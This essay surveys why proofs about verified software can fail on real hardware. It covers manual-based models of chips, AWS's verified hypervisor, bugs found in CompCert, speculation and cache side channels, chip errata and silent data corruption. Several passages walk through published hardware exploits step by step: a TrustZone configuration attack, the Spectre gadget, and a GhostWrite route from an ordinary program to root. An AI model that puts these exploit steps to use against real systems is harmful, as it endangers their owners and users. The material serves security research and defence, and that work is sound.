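A modern system-on-chip puts processor cores, memory controllers, network interfaces and accelerators on one piece of silicon. Programmers learn how these interact from a reference manual that can run to thousands of pages of prose. *Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues, 2026) transcribes the security-relevant parts of the manuals for eight such platforms into a formal language, then uses a solver to search for sequences of operations that would break the intended isolation.

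On the ThunderX-1, a 48-core server chip, the solver found a previously unknown vulnerability. The chip uses Arm TrustZone, which divides software into a Secure world and a Non-Secure world. A controller in front of the memory compares each request with up to four regions, each marked as open or closed to Non-Secure software. The attack takes two steps:

1. Non-Secure software writes to the controller's own settings and marks one region, which overlaps the protected memory, as open.
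2. It then overwrites the protected memory through that region.

The chip's designers had protected the memory, but the software that the settings were meant to restrain could change those settings. Tests on the real chip showed the same flaw. Marvell, the current vendor, confirmed it, said that it also affects its current OCTEON processors, and issued a fix. The manual had described the behaviour correctly, but Fiedler and colleagues could read it only under a non-disclosure agreement. Any software proof that assumed Secure memory was isolated on this chip would have had a false premise.

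In a simplified version of the model, the repair is to accept changes to the settings only from the Secure world. With this repair, the solver found no two-step attack. The researchers then used induction to cover any number of steps. Their invariant is that every region is unused, closed to Non-Secure software, or entirely outside the protected memory. The solver checks that the invariant holds after start-up, that every possible step preserves it, and that the protected memory cannot change while it holds.

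The Raspberry Pi Pico 2, by contrast, was safer than its manual described. According to the manual, a privileged Non-Secure core can set the security level of the DMA engine, and the solver found an attack that used this to get around TrustZone. But when the researchers tried the attack on a real Pico 2, the chip silently ignored the writes meant to change the security level. They then proved that a suitable configuration protects a region of memory, assuming that the chip behaves as it did in their tests rather than as the manual describes.

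In both cases the solver produced a concrete attack that somebody could try on a board. If the manual describes a safe chip but the real chip is unsafe, the solver returns a proof, and there is no attack to try. Fiedler and colleagues identify this as the limit of their method and suggest working from the hardware instead, by testing it automatically or by verifying the circuit against the Sockeye model. The assumptions they list include that the manual is accurate and that the parts they omitted are not critical to security. The models also treat each memory request as finishing before the next begins, which real hardware does not guarantee.

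Their work makes seL4's DMA assumption look realistic rather than overcautious. On the ASPEED AST2600, a chip for managing servers remotely, the built-in network interface always counts as Secure, so any Non-Secure software allowed to program it could read and write Secure memory. The researchers found a safe configuration, but it requires the network driver to run in the Secure world.

### A verified hypervisor in commercial use

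Cloud companies often run several customers' virtual machines on the same server, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that it had verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, a part of its hypervisor. The servers that use it run on Amazon's Graviton5 processor and launched in June 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). InfoQ also relayed a claim that no other major public cloud had put formally verified isolation into production.

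The design reduces the amount of code that must be proved correct. According to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the main hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has its former privileges. Any operation that touches a customer's machine must go through the isolation engine, which checks each request. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine mainly controls the stage-two translation tables. These convert the addresses that a virtual machine treats as physical into real ones, so the isolation depends on the processor applying the tables correctly, much as it does in seL4.

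AWS used Isabelle/HOL, the same proof assistant as seL4. The models and proofs had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan announced them, and Becker, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026. The proofs show that the verified operations behave as specified and that virtual machines can neither read nor alter each other's private data. They cover creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but not yet the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. PCI devices commonly use DMA, so the proofs don't yet cover the management of some of the riskiest hardware.

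In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi tells customers that isolation is "mathematically assured across all possible scenarios", and only later limits this claim to the operations verified so far. The post says the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, and leaves further detail to a white paper. Mulligan, writing for researchers, says there are no memory errors or crashes "providing our modelling assumptions are accurate". Following Cohn's advice to state what a proof covers and assumes would improve Saidi's post.

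AWS's customers still have to trust the compiler, unlike seL4 users on the supported architectures. Removing the need for that trust would take a lot of work. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod consider proving, down to the binary, that a hypervisor written in Rust securely contains untrusted AI components. The proof would need well-validated models of the processor architecture, Rust, the compiler's intermediate language, and the process that links and loads the program. Each existing model of this kind took a large research group years to build.

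AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that different customers' instances never share the caches closest to a core or run on threads of the same core, which rules out timing leaks that depend on sharing those resources. The argument does not cover other resources that tenants of one server may share, such as the path to main memory.

Conformance testing could show how well the model matches the hardware. Amazon Science mentions such testing but does not describe any. AWS has released its general proof library and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Their review could show what the theorems cover and what their stated assumptions are, but not that a Graviton5 chip satisfies those assumptions.

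### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Two studies looked for bugs in verified software by testing it rather than by reading its list of assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that each coordinate several computers over a network. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs to find compilers that translated them wrongly. The compilers they tested included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program specifies.

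| Where the bug lay | Distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| The verified protocol or translation steps | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code next to the verified part | 11 | 6 |
| The specification or the machine model | 3 | 2 |
| The verification tools | 2 | 0 |

The CompCert column omits a few crashes. The zeros in the top row are good evidence for verification, especially because the same random tests exposed more than 325 bugs across all the compilers. After developers fixed the early faults, Yang and colleagues tested a later version of CompCert for about six CPU-years and found no more wrong-code errors.

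Most of the distributed-systems bugs were in code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, for example, a client could insert extra commands into a request because of how this code packed messages. None of the 16 bugs concerned a processor, but like gaps in a hardware model, they arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions about how something outside them behaved.

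CompCert's two machine-model bugs concern hardware. On a PowerPC processor, one instruction reserves space on the stack, the memory area that holds a function's local data, by moving the stack pointer by a given offset. The offset must fit in a signed 16-bit field. For a function with a lot of local data, CompCert produced an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. CompCert's model of the PowerPC had no size limit on offsets, so the instruction was legal in the model and the proof succeeded.

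The instruction did no harm because the assembler, the unverified tool that turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected it, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. If the assembler had silently cut the offset to 16 bits, −44,432 would have become 21,104 (−44,432 + 65,536). The stack pointer would then have moved that many bytes in the wrong direction, into data that other functions were still using.

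An audit of CompCert's assumptions could easily have missed the size limit. The list would have included something like "the PowerPC model is accurate", and an auditor would have agreed that this was an assumption and moved on. That assumption covered thousands of facts, including the size limit. seL4's assumption that the hardware works as the model predicts and AWS's assumption that the hardware is correct are just as broad. An auditor can check whether a listed assumption is reasonable, but can't learn from the list about a fact that nobody thought to include.

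Testing the finished system can find such facts because the test runs on the real machine, whether or not anyone has modelled the relevant part. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code that could detect 13 of their 16 bugs. Fiedler and colleagues also recommend putting a known bug into the model to see whether the verifier finds it. If it doesn't, the model is missing something that the bug depends on. They point out that this check is hard to do with several popular proof tools, which cannot produce counterexamples. The check also requires somebody to have thought of the bug.

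## Timing, caches and speculation: behaviour the model leaves out

The last assumption on seL4's list is that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow. This is false on ordinary processors, where attackers have extracted cryptographic keys and browser memory through channels that no ISA describes. Most of these attacks leave the proved theorems true but useless for keeping secrets. A worse family of attacks makes the hardware model itself false.

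### How a cache reveals another program's memory accesses

A read from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so processors keep copies of recently used data in caches. A cache stores data in lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes, and the address of a piece of data determines which set of lines may hold it. The first-level data cache of a Raspberry Pi 2, for example, has 128 sets of four lines each. When a set is full, loading another line into it replaces one of the four.

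Programs that take turns on a processor share these sets. Suppose program A fills one set with four lines, and then program B runs. If B reads an address that belongs to the same set, B's data displaces one of A's lines, and A's next read of that line is slow. The delay reveals roughly which address B used, although A never read B's memory. If B was reading a table entry whose position depends on its key, the delay also reveals something about the key.

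The ISA leaves timing open so that designers can make processors faster. Lau (2026) points out in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* that a cache can legitimately return data in one cycle when it holds the data and in twenty when it doesn't. A processor can therefore comply fully with its ISA even if its delays reveal a key. Lau adds that a specification can't fix this just by listing the permitted delays, because which of them occurs could still depend on the secret. Clarkson and Schneider's model that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same flaw.

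Security engineers already knew about these problems. In 1973, Butler Lampson described how information could leak through a system's performance. The Orange Book, an American set of criteria for evaluating secure computers, later required formal analysis of storage channels, which carry information in stored values. It accepted informal analysis of timing channels because formal analysis was "beyond current technology". Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker could recover RSA keys by timing the operations that used them, and Brumley and Boneh showed in 2005 that this could work against a server across a network. seL4's confidentiality proof makes much the same division as the Orange Book, covering storage channels but not timing channels.

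### A bounds check that works and a secret that leaks

Speculative execution made the problem much worse. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, it guesses the outcome, saves a checkpoint of its registers and carries on. If the guess was right, it keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the checkpoint, and the program's registers and memory look as though nothing had happened. Designers therefore assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security.

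Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed otherwise with two lines of C:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose `array1` has 16 elements and an untrusted caller supplies an unsigned `x`. A verifier can easily prove that the code never reads outside `array1`, because in the ISA's sequential semantics each instruction finishes before the next begins. If `x` is 1,000, the comparison fails, the second line does not run, and the function has read only `array1_size`. The same is true for every `x` of 16 or more, and any smaller `x` is in range.

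The model now includes speculation and a cache. Suppose the memory location 1,000 bytes past the start of `array1` holds a secret byte with the value 83. Earlier calls all used valid values of `x`, so the branch predictor predicts that the check will pass.

| What the processor does | Registers and memory | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| It starts the comparison, but has to wait for `array1_size` to arrive from memory | No change | No line of `array2` present |
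| It guesses that the check will pass and reads `array1[1000]`, which gives 83 | The value 83 is provisional | Still no line of `array2` |
| It multiplies 83 by 256 and requests `array2[21248]` | The result is provisional | The line that contains `array2[21248]` comes in |
| `array1_size` arrives, the check fails, and the processor restores its checkpoint | Same as if the second line had never run | The line stays |

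In the third row, the secret determines which line of `array2` is loaded into the cache. Each of the 256 possible byte values corresponds to a different line. An attacker who can read `array2` can time one read for each value, and the read for 83 is the fast one. Without read access, the attacker can get the same information from which other lines were displaced from the cache.

The theorem about the bounds check is still true. In the ISA, only completed instructions read memory, and none of them read outside the array. The chip also matches the ISA model as far as that model goes, since registers and memory end up exactly as predicted. Kocher and colleagues say that speculation violates the secrecy of memory but not its integrity. The failure was in an unstated step from "the program never reads this byte" to "nobody can learn this byte by running the program". Two runs that differ only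 in the secret, 83 in one and 84 in the other, show the failure formally. They are identical in the ISA model. In the model with a cache, one run loads the line at 21,248 and the other loads the line at 21,504, so noninterference is false in that model. Checking the original proof more carefully would not have revealed this.

The attack worked on every Intel and AMD processor that Kocher and colleagues tested, and on several ARM-based phone chips. Unoptimised demonstration code read about 10 kilobytes a second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet, whose processor could speculatively run at least 188 simple instructions past the check. A JavaScript version read private memory from the browser process it ran in. Chrome makes its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, so the researchers made their own clock from a second thread that only counted.

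In the ISA, a program that tries to read the operating system's memory triggers a permission fault, and the read has no effect. Meltdown, which researchers disclosed at the same time as Spectre, broke this assumption on the affected Intel processors. The forbidden value reached the following instructions before the fault took effect, and those instructions could leave a trace of it in the cache. Meltdown thus bypassed the memory protection that isolates the kernel. A patch that separated kernel memory from user programs stopped Meltdown but not Spectre, because in Spectre the victim's own code reads memory it is allowed to read.

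The documentation was as much of an obstacle as the hardware. Certain Intel instructions seemed to stop speculation in practice, but Intel's manual guaranteed only that the processor discards the results of speculative instructions, which had never been in doubt. After Intel engineers saw a draft of the Spectre paper, they said that Intel would redefine one of these instructions, `lfence`, to specify that it blocks speculative execution. Until then, the manual provided no basis for a proof that relied on this behaviour. Kocher and colleagues wanted ISAs to state in general what a processor may and may not reveal.

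### One location with two addresses

Caches affect how long things take, but they can also undermine the integrity half of a kernel proof. The proofs of seL4 and of Prosper, a family of small verified kernels for ARM, both treated the cache as invisible. Guanciale, Nemati, Dam and Baumann used the cache to subvert the memory protection of a Prosper hypervisor, in a paper included in *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), a thesis on verified memory isolation.

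The attack depends on a setting in the page tables. Operating systems can mark a page of memory as uncacheable, which they need for device registers, and two virtual addresses can refer to the same physical location. If one address is cacheable and the other is not, the cache and the memory can end up holding different values for that location. Suppose a location holds 0, and a security policy permits 0 and forbids 1:

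1. The victim reads the location through the cacheable address, so the cache now holds 0.
2. The attacker writes 1 through the uncacheable address. The write goes straight to memory, and the cached copy remains 0.
3. The victim checks the value against the policy, gets 0 from the cache and approves it.
4. The cache needs the space and drops the line. Nothing has changed the cached copy since it came in, so the cache does not write it back.
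5. The victim uses the value and gets 1 from memory.

In a model without caches, a read returns the most recently written value, so step 3 would return 1 and the victim would reject it. The model therefore rules out the real run. The faithfulness premise is false here, as it was for the valve controller with 16-bit integers, so the integrity theorem does not apply to the machine. The hypervisor was a natural target because it lets a guest operating system prepare page tables in the guest's own memory and then checks them before using them.

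Confidentiality can fail in a similar way. The attacker leaves one value in the cache and a different one in memory, lets the victim run, and reads the location again. The result depends on whether the victim's accesses evicted the cache line. This reveals the same information as a timing attack, but the attacker reads it as a stored value and needs no clock. The attack therefore uses a storage channel, which confidentiality proofs normally claim to cover, and it is much less affected by the noise that slows timing attacks. On a Raspberry Pi 2, Guanciale and colleagues recovered a 128-bit AES key from an encryption service inside TrustZone, using at most 850 encryptions and less than a second of analysis.

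According to reference manuals, mismatched settings can lead to unpredictable behaviour. The hardware is deterministic, however, so an attacker can find out what it does with these settings and rely on it. A verifier might reasonably have taken the manuals' warning as permission to ignore such settings, but it deters only people who want their programs to work. In the TrustZone case, the secure software isn't informed when the untrusted operating system sets up the conflicting addresses.

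The repair keeps most of the old proof. It adds a cache to the hardware model and defines a location as coherent if an unmodified cached copy of it always equals the value in memory. Two theorems then replace the assumption that caches are invisible. The first is that critical memory, including the page tables, cannot change while untrusted software runs, either by a direct write or because the cache evicts a line. The second is that the machine with a cache behaves exactly like the machine without one while the kernel runs. The proof has to be split this way because an untrusted guest can make any of its own memory incoherent, regardless of what is proved about the kernel.

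The second theorem requires that the kernel not use incoherent data. The kernel can refuse any input outside a region of memory that is always cacheable, or it can flush each location the attacker has used before the kernel reads it. Existing tools can check much of the kernel code against the simpler cacheless model, and the hypervisor's integrity proof has been repaired in this way for a machine with one core. The repair leaves timing channels open. For confidentiality, Guanciale and colleagues adapted a separate tool that analyses the trusted software's binary code for cache storage channels.

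### Constant-time code and its assumptions

Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers can time their programs, so they write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. A constant-time PIN checker compares every digit, even after finding a wrong one, and combines the differences at the end. More generally, secrets must not affect which way a branch goes, which memory addresses the program accesses, or the operands of any instruction whose duration depends on those operands. The AES service on the Raspberry Pi broke the rule about addresses because it looked up table entries at positions that depended on the key.

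The guarantee has the same structure as the inference from model to machine. Let L(p, s) be the list of branch outcomes, memory addresses and operands of variable-time instructions when the program runs with public input p and secret s.

- Software premise: L(p, s) = L(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′.
- Hardware premise: the running time depends only on p and on L(p, s).
- Conclusion: the running time does not depend on the secret.

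A verifier can prove the software premise, and all code in the verified libraries HACL* and EverCrypt must follow this discipline. The hardware premise is usually an informal belief about processors, and it has turned out to be false in several ways.

The simplest behaviour the model omits is variable-time multiplication. HACL* relies on integer multiplication taking constant time, but Lau notes that on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors it does not. If a multiplier finishes early when one operand is zero, its timing reveals whether a secret operand is zero. Adding multiplication to L fixes this but makes the software premise harder to meet.

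Speculation is a more serious problem, because L lists only what happens in sequential execution. In the two-line Spectre example, no branch or address depends on the secret in any sequential run, but a wrong guess by the processor produces an address that does. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, names cryptography and the isolation of untrusted code as the two areas most affected. It also describes attacks in which the processor mispredicts the flow of data rather than a branch, for instance by wrongly guessing whether two addresses refer to the same location. Code with no branches may therefore still be at risk.

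GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, does not depend on the processor mispredicting what a program will do. It exploits a prefetcher in some Apple processors, a mechanism that loads data before the program requests it. This prefetcher checks values in memory and fetches data from any that look like addresses. Constant-time code keeps secrets out of the addresses it uses but may store them as data, which the prefetcher can then treat as addresses. The researchers recovered keys from constant-time implementations of several cryptographic algorithms by choosing inputs that would make an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about the key was right.

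Hertzbleed (2022) breaks the premise without using a cache. Processors adjust their clock frequency to stay within power and heat limits, and the power an instruction uses depends slightly on the data it handles. Two runs of a constant-time program can therefore take the same number of cycles but different amounts of time, a difference that even a model that counts every cycle correctly would not capture. The researchers used this difference to recover keys remotely from a constant-time implementation of SIKE, a key-exchange scheme.

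Even a carefully written contract can omit a leak. When Lau set out to prove that a small processor leaked only what a constant-time contract allowed, the work exposed an error in the contract. Some system registers hold the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so the contract must treat anything a program writes to them as public.

### Intel SGX and Foreshadow

A cloud customer may not trust the company that runs the server. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) address this with enclaves, regions of memory that the processor protects even from a malicious operating system. Enclaves are meant to shrink the trusted computing base, so that the customer has to trust the processor but not the cloud provider.

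Intel excluded microarchitectural side channels from SGX's threat model. Enclaves share caches and predictors with everything else on the chip, and closing every channel through them would have meant redesigning or partitioning much of the processor. Intel left developers to write enclave code that resists side channels, which in practice meant constant-time code. This division of labour was defensible as long as the enclave's own behaviour was the only source of leaks.

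Foreshadow, published in 2018, removed that condition by applying the mechanism behind Meltdown to enclaves. SGX normally answers an outsider's read of enclave memory with a dummy value. But the operating system controls the page tables, and if it marked a page as absent, the affected processors would briefly pass along whatever the nearest cache held for that page, including enclave data. Constant-time code gave no protection, because the attack did not depend on what the enclave's code did with its secrets. The researchers also extracted the keys that SGX uses to prove to a remote customer that an enclave is genuine. An attacker with those keys could impersonate an enclave, which put customers at risk even if their own enclaves had not been attacked.

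An exclusion from a threat model is an assumption like those on seL4's list, and in this case the rest of the design depended on it. Lau writes that SGX's successors, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, mitigate some timing attacks but still leave timing channels open.

### What a successful attack can establish

New attacks keep disproving assumptions that earlier defences relied on. In January 2025, researchers published two attacks on Apple processors, SLAP and FLOP. SLAP exploits a mechanism that predicts which address a load will use next, while FLOP exploits one that predicts the value a load will return. An analysis that assumes the processor speculates only about branches misses both attacks. VMScape, published in September 2025, showed that on many AMD and some Intel processors a virtual machine could influence branch predictions in the host's hypervisor software and read its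 memory. An analysis therefore cannot assume that these processors keep guest and host predictions separate.

A successful attack disproves noninterference on the processor attacked, but it may be weak evidence about other processors. Kocher and colleagues found that some of their tests worked on Intel's Skylake chips but not on the older Haswell chips, and concluded that nobody could tell whether a given piece of code was safe on all the processors then in use.

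A failed attack establishes much less, since noninterference is a claim about every pair of secrets and every observation. Defences aimed at known attacks can likewise miss others. One proposal after Spectre was to hide the effects of speculative reads on the cache until the processor confirms its guess. Kocher and colleagues had argued in 2018 that this would not be enough, because speculative instructions also compete for the memory bus and the arithmetic units. Researchers later demonstrated attacks that use this contention, in which instructions the processor eventually discards delay older ones that it keeps. Partitioning a shared cache also leaves other shared structures, such as the TLB and the connections between cores, open to similar contention.

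GhostMinion, a later defence, lets an instruction affect the timing only of instructions that come after it in program order. Lau reports no known attack on the idea itself, but also no verified implementation, and says it is unclear how the rule interacts with prefetchers. The published description left a detail open, and a modelling tool called Pensieve found an attack on one reading of the scheme. Ruling out undiscovered channels requires listing what the hardware is allowed to reveal and proving that it reveals nothing else. Such proofs now exist for some small processors.

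## Chip errors, silent corruption and bit flips: behaviour that contradicts the model

Most timing attacks do not contradict a hardware model. But chips in use also do things that the model rules out. They return wrong quotients, write to memory that a program is not allowed to change, and lose stored bits. Some of these errors come from the design and are present in every copy of the chip. Others affect only a few defective chips, or appear when an attacker disturbs the memory.

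### Design errors

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, an American mathematics professor, found that his computer's Intel Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. The chip worked out each quotient step by step, looking up each digit in a built-in table. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. Most divisions never used those entries, but 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A model that assumes correct division rules out that result, so proofs that relied on this assumption did not carry over to these chips.

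Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter the Pentium's division error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once in 24 days. Intel had assumed about a thousand divisions a day on random numbers, and IBM had assumed millions on the kind of numbers people type into spreadsheets. How often a chip departs from its model can therefore depend heavily on the program, so a rate measured for one program may be useless for another. Intel eventually offered to replace every affected chip and took a charge of $475 million.

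Manufacturers still find design errors after chips go on sale, and list them in documents called errata. *RemembERR*, a database of errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022, contains 1,128 distinct entries, 743 from Intel and 385 from AMD. Some bugs persisted for 11 processor generations. About half of the errors appear only when two or more kinds of trigger coincide, so tests that vary one condition at a time miss them. The most common triggers are writes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling, in which the chip slows down to save power. Instruction-set models rarely represent power states, so verifiers can't learn from them that waking from sleep might matter. The manufacturers suggested no workaround for 35.9% of the Intel errata and 28.1% of the AMD ones.

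Many errata have no bearing on a given proof. Sturton (2017) reported in *Exploitable Bugs in Hardware Designs* that roughly 9% of then-recent AMD errata were critical to security. But the lists keep growing. In November, AMD (2025) added 23 errata to the guide it had first published for one processor family in December 2022. Anyone who had checked a proof's assumptions against the earlier list would have to check them again.

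Some design errors also go unnoticed for many years. In August 2024 researchers at the security company IOActive published Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors going back to about 2006. These processors have a System Management Mode, in which firmware runs with more privilege than the operating system, and a lock that is supposed to freeze the mode's configuration. An attacker who already controlled the operating-system kernel could change the configuration despite the lock, and then run code invisible to the operating system. Sinkclose defeats a proof that the firmware stays intact under a hostile kernel, because that proof would depend on the lock working, but it doesn't help anyone break into a verified kernel from outside.

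### How GhostWrite voids an isolation proof

Because the RISC-V ISA is open, many companies make processors for it, and these processors should all give the same result for the same instruction. Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025), in *RISCover*, ran short random instruction sequences on eight commercial processors and looked for differences in the results. Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, quotes one of the researchers comparing the method to trying the code 0000 on five hotel safes and, if only one opens, concluding that something is probably wrong with it.

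Within a second of testing, the method flagged a vector-store instruction on the XuanTie C910, a processor from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. When the instruction received an address the program had no right to use, the C906, another T-Head processor, reported a fault, but the C910 did not. The researchers called the flaw GhostWrite. It also affects the larger C920.

Suppose a verified kernel runs on a C910 and keeps program A apart from everything else. The isolation argument needs two statements:

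- Proved about the kernel: the page tables never let A write to memory that belongs to the kernel or to another program.
- Assumed about the processor: every write by an unprivileged program goes through the page tables.

Together they imply that A cannot change anyone else's memory. Now A attacks:

1. A puts a physical address in one register and a byte of its choice in another. The address is inside the kernel's code.
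2. A executes the faulty instruction. The processor should treat the address as virtual and translate it, which would end in a fault. Instead it skips the translation and writes the byte to that physical address.
3. A repeats this until it has rewritten the kernel routine that reports which user is running a program. The routine now always answers 0, the number of the all-powerful root user.
4. A starts `su`, a standard program for switching users. `su` asks the kernel who is calling, gets the answer 0, and gives A full control without asking for a password.

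The page tables were correct when step 2 ran, so the proved statement was true at that moment. Only the assumption about the processor was false. After step 3, the kernel in memory is no longer the verified program, so not only is isolation lost, but every other theorem about the kernel also stops applying to the code that is running.

Thomas and colleagues carried out this attack on ordinary Linux. It worked every time on three C910 boards and took less than a second. They could also read any memory by filling the machine with page tables and then using GhostWrite to redirect one of them, which took between 32 and 94 seconds. On a verified kernel, this variant would make the proved statement false too, since the page tables would contain an entry that the kernel never wrote. In another test, they used the instruction to change the voltage on the board's output pins, which they confirmed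 with a voltmeter.

The faulty instruction is not part of the standard RISC-V vector extension, so a verifier could easily have left it out of the model. The proof would still not have applied to the chip, because its assumption covers every instruction an unprivileged program can execute, documented or not, and an attacker can try all of them.

Intel and AMD can correct some design errors with microcode, an updatable layer inside the processor, but the affected RISC-V chips have no such layer. Linux has disabled the vector extension on them since version 6.14, so the faulty instruction now causes an exception. Disabling it makes copying memory on the C910 up to 33% slower than the fastest vector code. A proof could use the same fix by showing that the kernel never enables the extension. It would then need to assume only that writes go through the page tables while the extension is off.

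A processor can also behave incorrectly because of software beneath the ISA. On one board with a SiFive processor, storing zero at an address that was not a multiple of the word size sometimes stored −1 instead, because the firmware that emulated these stores had a bug. The vendor has since fixed it. An ISA model represents the store as a single instruction, so a proof would have treated the firmware as part of the hardware.

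### Why chip verification misses such errors

Chipmakers test their designs heavily before production, partly because mistakes are hard to fix later. *Fuzzing Hardware Like Software* (2022) notes that hardware flaws "may undermine even formally verified software". In *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), Dessouky, Gens and colleagues measured how well the usual methods find flaws that software can exploit. They tried to detect each of 31 bugs in an open RISC-V chip design using a formal verification tool that chipmakers commonly use. They had planted most of the bugs themselves, with help from Intel engineers.

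The researchers knew where all 31 bugs were, but the tool found only 15. For 14 of the 31, the researchers could not write a property for the tool to check. The tool found 15 of the other 17. So 14 of the 16 misses were requirement gaps, which a stronger proof engine would not have fixed.

Dessouky and colleagues call the hard cases HardFails and give four properties that make a bug hard to find:

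- The bug depends on several circuit modules at once. The number of combined states grows so fast that the tool ran out of memory when the researchers tried to load the whole chip.
- The harm lies in timing, which the tool's properties could not express.
- The harm lies in what a cache holds, and the tool reasoned about registers.
- The circuit is safe or unsafe depending on what the firmware does with it. In one planted bug, an encryption unit kept its key in unprotected memory. The firmware chose the location, so nobody could tell from the circuit alone that anything was wrong.

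They also ran a competition in which 54 teams looked for the bugs, mostly by reading the design and simulating it. Every team missed an error planted in the memory bus. If an invalid request was still pending, the bus accepted the next request without checking it, so one program could flood the bus with invalid requests while a second wrote to privileged memory. The formal tool detected this error, but only after a lot of work by people who already knew where it was.

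The study is from 2018 and used a small design, so its detection rate may not describe current practice. GhostWrite shows a simpler way for an error to escape verification. T-Head publishes source code for the C910, but that code leaves out the vector extension, which contains the flaw. Even a complete proof about the published circuit would have missed the flaw, because the circuit on sale is different.

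Simulation is also slow. Cascade, a leading tool that tests circuit descriptions with random programs, ran 110 instructions a second on a simulated C906, while Thomas and colleagues ran about 18,000 a second on the real chip. They ran Cascade for 14 days on the published designs, and it found none of the vulnerabilities they had found. Their own method looks for disagreements between processors, so it can't detect an error that all the processors share.

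### Processors that miscalculate

A chip can be faulty even when its design is perfect. *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing* (Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2024) covers silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result and raises no error. It lists latent defects, defects that escape factory tests, ageing, and marginal defects, which appear only under certain conditions. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for processor researchers, faults from marginal defects are difficult to deal with by factory testing alone.

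Operators of very large data centres noticed the problem first, since they have enough machines to meet rare defects regularly.

| Company | Sample | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2021) | Its production fleet | Investigating suspicious failures and screening processors | A few faulty cores per several thousand machines |
| Meta (2021) | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Running a library of test programs across the fleet | Hundreds of faulty processors |
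| Alibaba (2023) | More than a million processors in 28 data centres | Tests before and during service, over 32 months | 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000 |

These rates are roughly consistent, and all of them are lower bounds because they exclude defects that no test triggers. They are far higher than someone who verifies software would probably guess.

At Meta, files were disappearing from a system that decompressed data. The cause was one core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it got many other calculations right. The program used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them.

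Google described a core that made a consistent mistake in AES encryption. Decrypting on the same core cancelled out the mistake and returned the original text, but decrypting on any other machine produced gibberish. Checking the result by decrypting it on the same core would not have revealed the mistake, and neither would a correctness proof of the encryption code.

The Alibaba figure is the fraction of processors that are faulty, not the fraction of calculations that go wrong. Someone who buys one processor will very probably get a good one, which may never miscalculate, but a faulty one may give the same wrong answer every day. At this rate, the chance of at least one faulty processor among 10,000 unscreened ones is about 97%.

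### Corrupted training runs

Training a large AI model occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and they constantly combine their results, so one faulty chip can affect the whole model. Google said in its 2023 report on the Gemini models that it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). It attributed six of them to silent corruption, a count that includes only the cases somebody noticed and diagnosed.

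*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of such faults. The pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, stayed similar, so an engineer watching only the loss would have seen nothing unusual. But the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, drifted away from those on the healthy machines, and training converged on different solutions. It is harder to tell whether the drifted models were worse, since many different sets of weights can predict text about equally well.

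Corruption is sometimes easier to notice. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) studied models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. A fault in one place could cause brief spikes in the loss, lasting changes in the weights, or NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every result calculated from it. Detecting suspicious weight updates and recomputing the latest training step effectively limited the damage. This works because many of these faults are intermittent. If a fault gave the same wrong answer every time, the recomputed step would be wrong too, unless it ran on another machine.

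Corruption is harder to detect when it affects fewer values. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports tests in which researchers deliberately corrupted values while training two small models. Their detector caught 86% of the events in one model and 78% in the other when they changed 100,000 values at once, but 43% and 41% when they changed ten. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

Corruption during training mostly doesn't undermine a proof about the finished neural network, because the proof is about the final weights and holds even if the network was badly trained. But the network may violate its specification if the hardware miscalculates while running it or if the stored weights change after verification.

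### Rowhammer on graphics processors

Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. This normally doesn't matter, because the memory restores every row's charge many times a second. But if a program reads one row many thousands of times between refreshes, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to change its value. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker uses this to change somebody else's memory while reading only memory it is allowed to read. An ordinary hardware model rules this out, because in the model a read never changes memory.

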